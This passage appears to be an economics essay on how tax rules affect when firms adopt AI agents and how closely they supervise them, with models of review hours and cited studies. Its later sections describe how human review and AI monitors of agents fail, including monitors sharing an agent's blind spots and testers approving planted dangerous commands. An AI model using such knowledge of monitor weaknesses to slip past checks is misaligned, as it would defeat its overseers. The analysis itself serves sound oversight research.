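State tax breaks may lower the fee more than expensing does. Epoch AI's cost model includes no sales tax on servers, because most states exempt data center equipment. A 6% sales tax would add more than twice as much to the price of servers as expensing saves. If servers account for 35% of the fee and the provider would have passed the tax on in full, the exemption lowers a $100,000 fee by about $2,000. Many data centers also pay reduced property tax. Epoch AI allows for this, but its estimate is uncertain because many of the tax agreements are incomplete or hard to compare.

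The sales tax exemption treats machines the same way as labor, since firms don't pay sales tax on wages either. It looks more like a special advantage in a state that taxes the computers other businesses buy.

AI companies get a more direct benefit from the rules on research. Firms can now deduct research costs immediately instead of spreading them over five years, as they had to before 2025. At an 8% discount rate, the change is worth about 3.6% of those costs. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing to train its models in 2025, according to figures from The Information that Epoch AI cites. If all of that spending counted as domestic research, the faster deduction would be worth almost $150 million, or about 3% of that year's revenue. But Anthropic lost money that year, so it would have had to save the deduction for later.

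Research costs don't rise with each extra customer, so tax breaks for research are more likely to bring forward the next model than to cut the price of the current one. A deployer can also benefit from these tax breaks if it writes its own software to connect a rented agent to its systems, because that work counts as research.

### The UK's Annual Investment Allowance

Tax breaks for buying equipment can even slow the spread of rented technology. DeStefano, Johnstone and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Capital Incentives Distort Technology Diffusion?* that UK firms that gained from one such tax break bought more equipment but were less likely to use cloud services or AI.

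The Annual Investment Allowance, introduced in April 2008, lets a firm deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, up to a yearly ceiling. It covers computers and software that a firm buys, but not cloud services, which a firm rents over the internet. The government changed the ceiling repeatedly, often with little warning. The ceiling began at £50,000, rose to £100,000 in 2010, fell to £25,000 in April 2012 and rose to £250,000 nine months later. By 2019 it was £1 million.

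These changes affected some firms more than others. A firm that spends £75,000 a year on equipment can immediately deduct an extra £1,000 of spending if the ceiling is £100,000, but not if it is £50,000. DeStefano and colleagues therefore treated a firm as affected in any year when the ceiling was above its usual investment. They measured usual investment in 2005 and 2006, before the government announced the policy, so that firms couldn't enter the affected group by changing their spending. They compared affected firms with the rest, using official surveys of investment and technology.

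| Outcome | Affected firms compared with others |
|---|---|
| Total capital investment, 2007–2013 | +61.7% |
| Computer hardware investment | +41.3% |
| Software investment | +27.8% |
| Land and buildings, which were not eligible | No detectable change |
| Use of any cloud service by 2013 | −16.5 percentage points |
| Use of big data analysis by 2019 | −18 percentage points |
| Use of AI by 2019 | −2.7 percentage points |

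The effect on cloud use is large, given that only 28% of the firms in the sample used the cloud in 2013. The fall in AI use is small in absolute terms but sizable relative to the 3.4% of firms that used AI in 2019. DeStefano and colleagues estimate that the allowance delayed the spread of AI in the UK by about 1.2 years, and that AI use would have been 30% higher without it. They also found that affected firms paid data analysts about 1.5% less than other firms did, with no significant change for other employees.

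The explanation is that buying and renting are partial substitutes. For example, a small firm that needs to store its sales records can buy a server or pay a cloud company every month. The allowance makes the server cheaper but doesn't change the monthly fee, which was already deductible. A firm that owns a server has less need for the cloud. AI systems at the time needed a lot of data and computing power, which were easier to get from the cloud, so a firm that stayed with its own server was less likely to start using AI.

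The pattern across services fits this account. Affected firms were about 9 to 10 percentage points less likely to rent databases, file storage or customer-management software. There was no significant difference for email or office software, which have less to do with owning a server. The effect on cloud use was 37 percentage points among firms with fewer than 50 employees and 14 among larger firms. An earlier OECD working paper, *Capital incentive policies in the age of cloud computing*, found that tax breaks for capital reduced cloud use in Germany and the UK.

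### Limits of the UK result

The evidence on investment is stronger than the evidence on cloud services and AI. Yearly investment figures show that affected and unaffected firms followed similar trends before the ceiling changed. The same check is not possible for cloud use, because DeStefano and colleagues assume that no firm used the cloud in 2007. They essentially compare later cloud use by firms that had invested little before the policy with later use by firms that had invested a lot, adjusting for size, age and ownership.

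Firms that invest little may be slow to take up new technology anyway. The estimated effect on cloud use fell from 16.5 percentage points to 9 when the economists allowed cloud use to grow at different rates in firms of different sizes, and to 12 when they allowed its growth to differ by industry. The lack of an effect on email counts against the idea that affected firms were behind on everything. Even so, the true effect on cloud use could well be about half the headline figure, and the figure for AI rests on a single survey year.

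The allowance also favored buying servers over renting them. A small firm could deduct the cost of its server immediately. Cloud companies could claim the allowance too, but they invest so far above its ceiling that they had to spread out the cost of nearly all their servers. US bonus depreciation has no ceiling, and since 2023 the UK has let companies expense most new equipment without limit. Cloud companies now get the deduction as well, which removes much of the tax reason to buy a server.

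The 1.2-year delay is a poor forecast for today's agents, mainly because the data end in 2019, before firms could rent them. AI in the survey meant machine learning or natural language processing, which a firm often had to build around its own data. A firm can now subscribe to a ready-made agent, and owning a server for its files doesn't make the agent less useful.

The researchers regard the delay as harmful to economic growth. Their later World Bank article, *Are Capital Incentives Slowing the Diffusion of Cloud, Big Data, and AI?*, suggests adapting tax breaks to support cloud services and AI. For someone who wants agents to spread more slowly, the same evidence points to a risk: ending a tax break for equipment could encourage some firms to rent AI sooner.

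### Firms that own their hardware

For a firm that rents AI agents, nearly all of the relevant tax gap between agents and employees comes from taxes on labor. Based on Anthropic's recent costs, ending expensing for data centers would raise a $100,000 agent fee by about 1%, while the employer's payroll tax can add as much as 7.65% to the cost of an accountant.

Depreciation rules directly affect a firm that owns its hardware, such as a bank that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers to keep customer data in-house. Suppose the bank's agent costs $100,000 a year to run, including $60,000 for the servers. On Epoch AI's assumptions about lifespan and the cost of capital, those servers would cost about $250,000 to buy. Losing expensing would cost the bank about $2,000 a year. That is roughly twice the effect on a renter, but only about a quarter of the payroll tax on a $100,000 employee.

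Expensing the servers cuts the bank's tax by $52,500 in the first year, compared with $10,500 under the ordinary schedule. Judging by studies of bonus depreciation, the larger first-year saving could influence a small bank more than the $2,000 a year.

Some long leases give the firm using the equipment the same tax treatment as an owner. To identify these leases, the IRS looks at who holds legal title, who pays for maintenance and taxes, and who bears the loss if the equipment breaks or becomes obsolete. AI companies are also starting to own more of the equipment they use. Tully reports that Anthropic plans to buy the chips for some data centers that other companies operate, so it could claim more of the deductions itself.

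A firm with idle servers of its own can also run more agents for little more than the cost of electricity, while a firm that pays by the token pays for every extra task. If expensing leads a bank to buy more servers than it needs at first, it can later give agents more work at that low cost.

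## How much a tax difference can change the timing of adoption

Agents are getting cheaper, so an agent that costs slightly more than a worker this year may cost less next year, whatever the tax rates are. For work that agents will eventually do more cheaply than people, taxes mainly affect when firms switch to agents.

### From a tax rate to a delay

The $60,000 clerk costs the wholesaler $64,590 a year including payroll tax. Suppose the wholesaler will switch to an agent at the break-even point, when the agent's full cost (including the fee, setup, checking and mistakes) falls to the same amount. A 30% tax on that full cost would delay the switch until the cost before tax fell to $49,685, because the tax would bring it back up to $64,590. If the cost before tax falls 20% a year, it takes about 14 months to fall from $64,590 to $49,685.

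In symbols, let C be the agent's full cost today, W the cost of the worker and g the continuous rate at which the agent's cost falls. After s years the agent costs C × e^(−g × s). Without the tax, it breaks even after ln(C ÷ W) ÷ g years. A tax that raises the cost by a share t changes this to ln((1 + t) × C ÷ W) ÷ g years. The difference between the two is

delay = ln(1 + t) ÷ g

C and W cancel out, so the delay is the same for a job that costs $20,000 as for one that costs $200,000. A tax on the worker that raises W by a share t makes the firm switch earlier by the same amount of time.

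The continuous rate, g, differs from the yearly percentage fall. A cost that falls 20% a year has a g of −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, and one that falls 13-fold a year has a g of ln 13, or about 2.56. The delays in the table are illustrative and assume that each rate of decline stays constant.

| How fast the full cost falls | 7.65% tax | 10.15% tax | 30% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold a year | 6 days | 8 days | 22 days |
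| 13-fold a year | 10 days | 14 days | 37 days |
| 4.7-fold a year | 17 days | 23 days | 62 days |
| 20% a year | 4 months | 5 months | 14 months |

The 7.65% column uses the employer's payroll tax rate and shows how much sooner the switch happens if the employer bears the whole tax. The 10.15% rate is the automation tax from the Brookings simulations. A 30% tax on the agent would roughly offset all the taxes on the $100,000 accountant if the wholesaler bore them all.

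### How fast costs are falling

The first three rates in the table come from Epoch AI's research on prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a model could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

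The price falls fastest, by about 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a score, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower average fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a 30% tax would delay adoption by 42 to 60 days.

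These are prices for answering test questions, and Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. The 13-fold rate fits work where the firm pays for little besides the AI. This is roughly the case for a retailer that already uses AI to translate its product descriptions and publishes them after an automatic check.

The wholesaler's invoices are closer to the 20% case. Someone has to connect the agent to the accounting software, decide which payments it may make and deal with the suppliers it pays wrongly. Most of that cost is people's time, which doesn't get 13 times cheaper each year. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that most businesses using AI had made no operational changes to support it. The changes others made were most often developing new workflows or training staff. The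 20% rate is an assumption, since the price studies cover only the model.

Many tasks will move from the fast case to the slow one. Suppose an agent costs $80,000 a year, half for tokens and half for integration and checking, and the token cost falls by a factor of 13 each year while the rest falls by 20%. The total drops by 56% in the first year, to about $35,100, but by only 26% in the second and 21% in the third, because by then nearly all the cost is integration and checking.

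A token tax is also weakened because it applies only to the part of the cost that is falling fastest. After the first year, tokens account for about $3,100 of the agent's full cost of $35,100. If the agent broke even at that point, a 30% token tax would add less than 3% to the full cost and delay the switch by about three weeks. A 14-month delay requires a tax on everything the firm spends to automate the task, including the wages of the people who check the agent.

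### What agents cost compared with workers

An AI bill doesn't always shrink when tokens get cheaper. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), while the wholesaler's clerk costs about $270 a day. Over 240 working days, the researcher's use comes to $576,000 a year. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the heaviest use reached $23,000 a day.

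The median had been just over $600 a day in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found a similar pace of growth. The bill can rise even as the price of a given task falls, because people give agents more tasks and harder ones, and move to newer models. *The Price of Progress* estimates that running the most capable models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as any fixed level of performance became cheaper.

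A 30% tax on $2,400 a day would be $720, more than twice the clerk's daily cost. But if a researcher's use doubles every month, the bill grows by 30% in about 12 days even without the tax. OpenAI is also an unusual deployer because it makes the models, so list prices overstate what it pays, and because faster research may be worth far more to it than faster invoicing is to a wholesaler.

Fortune reports that even at OpenAI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully required human intervention. Comparing AI bills with wages therefore leaves out part of the cost of using an agent.

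### Tasks near and far from break-even

A 30% tax changes the wholesaler's decision only while the agent's full cost before tax is between $49,685 and $64,590. Above that range the clerk is cheaper with or without the tax, and below it the agent is cheaper either way. If the agent costs $3,000, the tax would have to exceed 2,000% to make the clerk cheaper.

The number of marginal tasks at any time depends on how fast costs fall. If an agent's cost falls 13-fold a year, it drops from $64,590 to $3,000 in about 14 months, and each task spends only 37 days in the range where a 30% tax matters. If the cost falls 20% a year, the same drop takes about 14 years, so far more tasks are in that range at once.

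There may be fewer marginal tasks than either calculation suggests. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) of METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, argues that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. Agents solve many problems cheaply, but beyond a certain point more spending on them hardly helps, whereas more spending on people continues to produce results.

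If this is right, a tax would reduce firms' use of agents by more than it reduced the value they get from them. Suppose that spending 10% more on an agent raises the value of its work by only about 2%. A firm that spends the most profitable amount then gets $5 of value for each $1 it spends. A 30% tax would make it cut its use of the agent by about 28% but lose only about 6% of the value. The agent would still do the task, perhaps with fewer attempts at each problem or fewer automated checks.

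### Why firms adopt AI or don't

Surveys also suggest that price isn't what holds most firms back. The share of businesses that tell the US Census Bureau's two-weekly survey they use AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, Smith reports that the most common obstacle among firms in the state with no plans to use AI was relevance rather than cost. About 63% of these firms considered AI not applicable to their business, according to the Independent Tribune, a local newspaper. Lack of knowledge and concerns about privacy or security came next. Across the country, nearly 82% of firms with fewer than five employees also mainly said that AI wasn't applicable, the news site JBizNews reports.

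A tax can't delay adoption by a firm that sees no use for AI at any price. Some of these firms are probably mistaken, and they may adopt agents once a competitor or a software supplier shows them how. In that case the timing depends on how quickly the knowledge spreads.

Most firms that use AI have not replaced anyone with it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 66% of users rely on it only to help people with their tasks, and that AI had reduced employment at 2% of firms. Reductions were more common at firms that used AI in more parts of the business and spent more on adapting their operations. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment over the past three years, though on average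 the executives expected AI to cut it by 0.7% over the next three.

In the United Kingdom, the share of businesses with at least 10 employees that use AI rose from around 12% in late 2023 to around 35%, according to the Office for National Statistics. Only 4% of businesses using AI said the technology had reduced their headcount, The Next Web reports. The gap between labor and capital taxes can't explain much of this adoption, since AI has replaced so few workers. The gap could matter more if firms start to replace people on the scale that executives expect.

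These surveys are less informative about agents, because they generally count any use of AI. A firm whose sales staff draft emails with a chatbot counts the same as one whose agent pays invoices. The estimates also depend on the survey method. A Federal Reserve (2026) note compares estimates for late 2025 that range from 18% of firms to 78% in a survey that weights firms by employment.

Tax is not given as a reason for deploying agents in any of these survey findings or company figures. The UK government interviewed 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026 for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*. The report has sections on why firms adopt AI, what stops them and how AI affects operating costs, but none on tax.

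This is weak evidence that tax doesn't matter. A manager who wants to cut labor costs counts payroll tax as part of them and has no reason to mention it separately. Firms' stated reasons can also be a poor guide to what they later do. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries, according to TechInformed. A better test would compare the use of agents at firms whose payroll taxes rose by different amounts, such as after the recent increase in British employers' contributions.

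### Capability, competition and learning

The formula assumes that an agent can already do the task and only needs to become cheaper. If no agent can do it yet, firms have to wait for a better model, which may be so cheap when it arrives that the tax causes no delay. If it arrives at a high price, the price will probably fall quickly, and if it falls 75-fold a year, a 30% tax delays adoption by only 22 days. The seller could shorten that delay by giving up part of its early premium to cover the tax. A large tax could still postpone the model itself by reducing the revenue that pays for research, an effect the formula leaves out.

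Competition can make the delay shorter or longer. A wholesaler that expects its rivals to use agents to cut prices may adopt one before it pays for itself, to keep its customers, and a modest tax might not stop it. But many firms wait to see whether an agent works for someone else. If the tax delays the first firm by five months, the firms that would have copied it may also wait, even if their own break-even dates have already passed.

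Early adopters also lower costs for later adopters. They find out which tasks an agent handles badly, and software companies use those lessons to improve their products. A tax that postpones early adoption therefore slows the fall in costs. Suppose an agent's full cost falls 20% a year and the agent would break even in three years. A 30% tax adds 14 months. If the loss of early experience also slows the yearly fall from 20% to 17%, the agent breaks even after five years, two years later than it would have without the tax.

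The estimates also assume that firms respond only to cost. Firms that see a new tax on agents as a sign of stricter rules to come may wait longer than the formula predicts. Korean companies may have reacted this way when robot installations fell 28%.

Firms review their staffing only periodically. If each firm decides once a year, a 37-day delay makes no difference to about nine in ten firms, because the agent still breaks even before their next review. The remaining firms miss that review and adopt a full year later, so the average delay is still 37 days.

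A constant tax moves the break-even date of every task by the same amount, provided costs fall at the same rate, so it postpones the spread of agents without slowing it. If the number of firms using an agent would have doubled every three months without the tax, it still doubles every three months, but the growth starts 37 days or 14 months later. Insurers and regulators get that extra time to prepare, but they have the same amount of time to react once adoption begins. To slow the spread, the tax has to keep rising. Halving the rate at which an agent's taxed cost falls would require the tax to multiply the price by a further 1.12 every year if costs fall 20% a year, and by a further 3.6 if they fall 13-fold a year.

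## How taxes affect the human oversight of AI agents

A wholesaler that replaces a clerk with an AI agent also has to decide how much of the agent's work a person will check. Payroll and income tax apply to that person's wage, as they did to the clerk's. A labor tax therefore increases both what the wholesaler saves by replacing the clerk and what it pays to supervise the agent.

Suppose the clerk works 2,000 hours a year for $60,000, or $30 an hour. The wholesaler could replace the clerk with an agent that costs $3,000 a year. The wholesaler could let the agent run unchecked, or pay someone $30 an hour to review its payments for 10 hours a week, 50 weeks a year.

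| | Before payroll tax | With the employer's payroll tax |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $60,000 | $64,590 |
| Agent with 10 hours of review a week | $18,000 | $19,148 |
| Agent with no review | $3,000 | $3,000 |

Payroll tax adds $4,590 to what the wholesaler saves by replacing the clerk with an unreviewed agent, but only $3,442 if a person reviews the agent's work. The tax therefore makes either agent more attractive relative to the clerk, and adds $1,148 to the saving from skipping review. But most of that saving is the reviewer's wage, which accounts for $15,000 of the $16,148 a year. If reviewers bear some of the tax through lower pay, the tax matters even less.

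### An illustrative model of review hours

A simple model shows how a labor tax changes the amount of review a firm pays for. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that without review, the agent has a 20% chance each week of making a bad payment that costs $20,000 in total. The wholesaler bears half of the loss, and its suppliers and customers bear the rest. With h hours of review a week, the chance falls to

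20% × exp(−a × h)

where a measures how effective the review is. If a is 0.1, each hour removes about 9.5% of the remaining chance, so the first hour does more good than the tenth. The wholesaler keeps adding hours until another hour costs more than the harm it would otherwise expect to bear. It therefore buys

h = ln(a × p × s × D ÷ W) ÷ a

hours, where p is the chance of a bad payment without review, D is the total loss, s is the share of the loss that the wholesaler bears and W is the hourly cost of a reviewer, including tax.

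| | Reviewer's hourly cost | Loss the wholesaler bears | Weekly review | Chance of a bad payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labor tax | $30 | $10,000 | 19.0 hours | 3.0% |
| 30% labor tax | $39 | $10,000 | 16.3 hours | 3.9% |
| 30% labor tax, twice the share of the loss | $39 | $20,000 | 23.3 hours | 1.95% |

The tax reduces review by ln(1.3) ÷ a, or just over two and a half hours a week. Doubling the share of the loss that the wholesaler bears adds ln(2) ÷ a, or about seven hours. This is 2.6 times the effect of the tax, whatever the wage, the size of the loss or the effectiveness of review. The tax raises the remaining chance of a bad payment by 30%, while doubling the wholesaler's share halves it.

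A 30% tax is close to the upper limit for the United States. For the $100,000 accountant, payroll and income tax together equal roughly 30% of take-home pay, and they reduce review this much only if the employer bears all of the tax. The employer's payroll tax alone would cut review by about 44 minutes a week.

The tax can end review altogether when the wholesaler has little to lose. If the wholesaler bore only $1,800 of the loss, the first hour of review would save it about $34. That is more than the $30 an untaxed reviewer would cost but less than the $39 a taxed one would. The tax would therefore cut review from nearly two hours to none and raise the chance of a bad payment from 16.7% to 20%.

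### Tax and liability as ways to get more review

The law could undo the effect of a 30% labor tax by raising the wholesaler's share of the loss from 50% to 65%, which costs the government little. Abolishing labor taxes would cost it a great deal of revenue. Abolishing them only for reviewers would require the tax office to decide who counts as a reviewer, and firms would have good reason to call other employees reviewers.

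Liability also depends on how dangerous the agent is. A firm whose agent pays strangers faces much more liability than one whose agent drafts product descriptions, but a tax cut on review lowers the cost of review equally for both.

But liability gives a firm no further reason to review its agent's work where the firm already bears the whole loss, as the wholesaler does when it can't recover an overpayment its agent made to a supplier. A labor tax still discourages review in that case. Liability is also weak where the people harmed can't trace the mistake to a particular firm, or where the loss is more than the firm owns. A company with $50,000 in assets has no more to lose from a $10 million mistake than from a $1 million one, unless the law requires it to carry insurance.

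Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model how to divide liability between the user of an AI system and its manufacturer, which chooses the system's accuracy and price. If a law shifts liability from the manufacturer to the deployer, the deployer has more reason to review the agent's work, but the manufacturer has less reason to improve the agent.

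### The cost of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI gets cheaper, the main limit on its usefulness will be people's capacity to check what it does. In their model, firms automate a task if an agent costs less than the wage. They can afford to check the result if checking costs less than a set budget, which is the most they will pay for safety. The cost of checking is

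w × T ÷ S

where w is the wage of the person who checks, T is the time it takes for a mistake to come to light and S is that person's experience. A programming error may show up in seconds, while a bad investment can take years. Catalini and his co-authors argue that a long wait makes checking expensive even if it takes little work, because the person who approved the decision remains responsible until the outcome is known.

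A labor tax that raised wages could affect a task twice, because the wage influences both whether a firm uses an agent and whether it has a person check the agent's work. Suppose an hour of clerical work costs $30 from a person and $35 from an agent, so a person does it. Checking the agent's work would take a person 20 minutes and cost $10, and the firm would pay up to $12 for the check. A 30% labor tax raises the clerk's cost to $39 and the cost of checking to $13. The firm would then switch to the agent, which is now cheaper than the clerk, and leave its work unchecked because checking costs more than $12.

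Experienced people check AI agents' work faster, but their pay may rise by more than their speed. If someone with twice the experience checks twice as fast but earns three times as much, each check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues expect this to leave many high-stakes tasks unchecked. In the United States, payroll tax adds relatively little to the cost of experienced checkers, because it takes a smaller share of high wages.

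The model also supports making firms liable for harm. Catalini and colleagues find that a firm spends more on checking if it bears more of the harm or runs more agents, and spends the minimum if it bears almost none of the harm. They add that one firm's checking produces tools and knowledge that other firms can use, so firms may check too little even without a labor tax. The model's cost curves are assumptions rather than estimates, so it gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

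### Why reliable agents are harder to supervise

In the review-hours model, the wholesaler reviews a better agent less. If the chance of a bad payment without review falls from 20% to 10%, the wholesaler cuts review by about seven hours a week, and the chance of a bad payment with review stays at 3.9%. The wholesaler takes the whole benefit as lower review costs. The risk starts to fall only when the chance of a bad payment without review drops below 3.9% and review stops completely.

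This assumes that reviewers do the work the firm pays them for. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that this becomes harder to ensure as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. If the agent rarely makes mistakes, a reviewer who approves everything will nearly always be right, so the firm has to pay more and more to make careful work worthwhile.

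Yin, Su and Li (2026) give a general proof in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a reviewer chooses how much effort to make, and the firm can't observe the effort but can find out whether each result was correct. Suppose checking an invoice carefully takes $2 worth of effort and catches any mistake, and the firm pays the reviewer a bonus for every correct invoice. If the agent gets one invoice in 10 wrong, careful checking raises the chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $20. If the agent gets one in 100 wrong, the bonus has to be at least $200, and the firm pays it on nearly every invoice.

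For simple bonuses like this one, the pay needed grows in proportion to 1 ÷ p, where p is the agent's error rate. More complicated rules, such as a prize for a perfect month, may slow this growth, but Yin and his co-authors prove that under any rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

A labor tax raises the cost of this bonus much less than improvements in the agent's accuracy can. A 30% tax raises the cost by 30%, as does a fall in the agent's error rate from 1% to 0.77%. A fall from 1% to 0.1% raises it tenfold.

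According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, firms may respond by delaying adoption, relying entirely on the AI and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Delaying adoption would slow automation, while relying entirely on the AI would produce the weakly overseen agents that worry safety researchers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the paradox weakens a key check on automation.

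Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes as a remedy. If the wholesaler puts a known error into one invoice in 50 and pays the reviewer $100 for each one caught, careful checking earns $2 an invoice on average, however reliable the agent is. A 30% labor tax then adds 60 cents an invoice, compared with $60 under the $200 bonus. The method works only if reviewers can't tell the planted mistakes from real ones. The problem may be smaller than the theory implies, because many people take pride in careful work, and a firm can see whether a reviewer opened an invoice before approving it.

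Reviewers can also lose the skill to spot mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automated systems wears down the skills it requires. One solution it lists is to have people record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. That would probably help, but the reviewer then does much of the work the clerk used to do, and the firm pays wages and payroll tax for those hours.

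*The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula, which it credits to Singh and colleagues, for the share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skills constant:

g ÷ (f × p + g)

Here p is the AI's failure rate, f is how fast people learn from failures and g is how fast they forget. If people learn 20 times as fast as they forget, they need to work on a third of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 83% when it fails 1% of the time. The result weakens if people also learn from checking correct work, but disappears only if checking teaches them as much as diagnosing a failure.

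### How closely firms supervise agents

The available evidence suggests that most firms check some of what their agents do, and that few leave them entirely unsupervised. There is much less evidence on whether the checks work.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agent products at the end of 2025. Supervision depends a lot on the kind of product. Some coding agents ask for approval before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments. Business platforms often let a firm build an agent step by step and then run it automatically, for example whenever an email arrives. Six of the 13 platforms could run agents this way with no human involved during the task.

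Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and four that act autonomously had none. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the products, so some products may have features that are not publicly documented. The index also describes what products allow, and deployers can be stricter. On HubSpot's platform, agents need approval by default, but a customer can turn this off.

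*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents about how they use them. Of 86 systems in production or pilot use, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. Developers kept the systems simple to make them reliable. These figures probably overstate supervision today, because the survey ended in October 2025 and drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks. Ten steps is also enough for an agent to read, approve and pay an invoice before a person intervenes.

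The same study shows why firms might want to cut review. Saving people's time was a reason for deployment in 72% of cases, and reducing risk in only 12%. In interviews, teams said the cost of running their agents was negligible compared with the cost of experts. For such a team, the reviewer may be the largest remaining expense.

Firms can reduce the expense of human review by choosing a better system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach the same level of reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. Choosing the second system reduces the amount of review by about a quarter, which lowers the expense much more than abolishing the employer's payroll tax on reviewers would.

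Company surveys also show partial supervision. In one by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 53% of organizations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but had people review riskier actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% said their agents were fully autonomous. In a survey of more than 900 senior leaders by the software company Dynatrace, the share using fully autonomous agents was also 13%, Quinn reports in *Only 13% of Firms Use Fully Autonomous AI*.

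Many of the checks are occasional, however. Monitoring was largely periodic at 59% of organizations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey. Deloitte, a consulting firm, found that about 80% of the organizations it surveyed lacked mature controls, such as clear rules about which decisions need approval. The Cloud Security Alliance also reported that 47% of respondents to another survey, commissioned by the security company Zenity, had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year.

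Usage records are better evidence than surveys because they show what people do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The share with human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and couldn't see later checks. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often test the results before using them.

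Anthropic also studied its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for problems instead. That may be a sensible way to supervise coding, but it would be riskier with payments, which the wholesaler can't always get back.

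A later experiment casts doubt on how well human approval works as a safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

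Reviewers who perform this badly add almost nothing to an AI check. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The result also suggests that the review-hours model overstates the value of long hours of review. If people catch less and less as they tire, the last few hours of review that a labor tax removes may have added little.

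Anthropic ran the test on its own product, and a tester may care less about stopping a dangerous command than an employee whose job depends on it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation that it was safe. He noted that auto mode would have missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

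### When AI does the checking

AI monitors complicate the case against labor taxes. A labor tax makes human review more expensive but adds little to the cost of AI checks, so it encourages firms to replace human review with AI checks. If the AI checks work better than review by a tired employee, the switch improves oversight.

Catalini and colleagues warn against relying on AI to monitor agents. An AI monitor may share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both use the same model, so it can approve the mistakes the agent is most likely to make. The firm would see a high rate of checking and wrongly conclude that it was safe. A monitor that catches obviously dangerous commands could still miss a forged invoice that looks normal.

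A token tax has the opposite effect to a labor tax because it applies to the monitor as well as the agent. Suppose the wholesaler's $3,000 agent uses $2,500 of tokens to process invoices and $500 to check its own payments. A 30% token tax adds $150 a year to the cost of checking. If AI checking reduces the chance of harm in the same way as human review does in the illustrative model, the wholesaler checks less, and the remaining chance of a bad payment rises by 30%.

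The wholesaler is unlikely to replace the AI monitor with a human reviewer. Even with the tax, the monitor costs $650 a year, which would pay for only about 20 hours of a reviewer's time at $32.30 an hour including payroll tax. A token tax would therefore be more likely to reduce AI checking than to increase human review. In this model, the agent's higher fee gives the wholesaler no reason to cut human review, because another hour of review is worth as much as before. A department with a fixed budget might still cut it.

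A token tax based on customers' bills would not cover safety checks that providers run without charge, while a tax on all the tokens a provider processes would. Anthropic, for example, stopped charging customers on some plans for the extra tokens that auto mode's safety checks use, according to Enterprise DNA, a training company. Lawmakers could exempt safety checks, but the exemption would be hard to define because an agent often checks its work in the same process that produces it.

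### Slower deployment and closer supervision

Delaying the switch doesn't by itself make the wholesaler supervise the agent more closely. In the formula, review hours depend on the reviewer's cost, the share of the loss that the wholesaler bears and how often the agent makes mistakes, but not on the date of the switch. If the agent improves during the delay, the wholesaler will buy less review when it switches.

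Some taxes would both delay the switch to AI agents and weaken human oversight of them. A 30% tax can delay the switch by as much as 14 months only if it also applies to reviewers' wages, and it would then reduce review just as a labor tax does. A token tax does not apply to wages, but it causes a much shorter delay.

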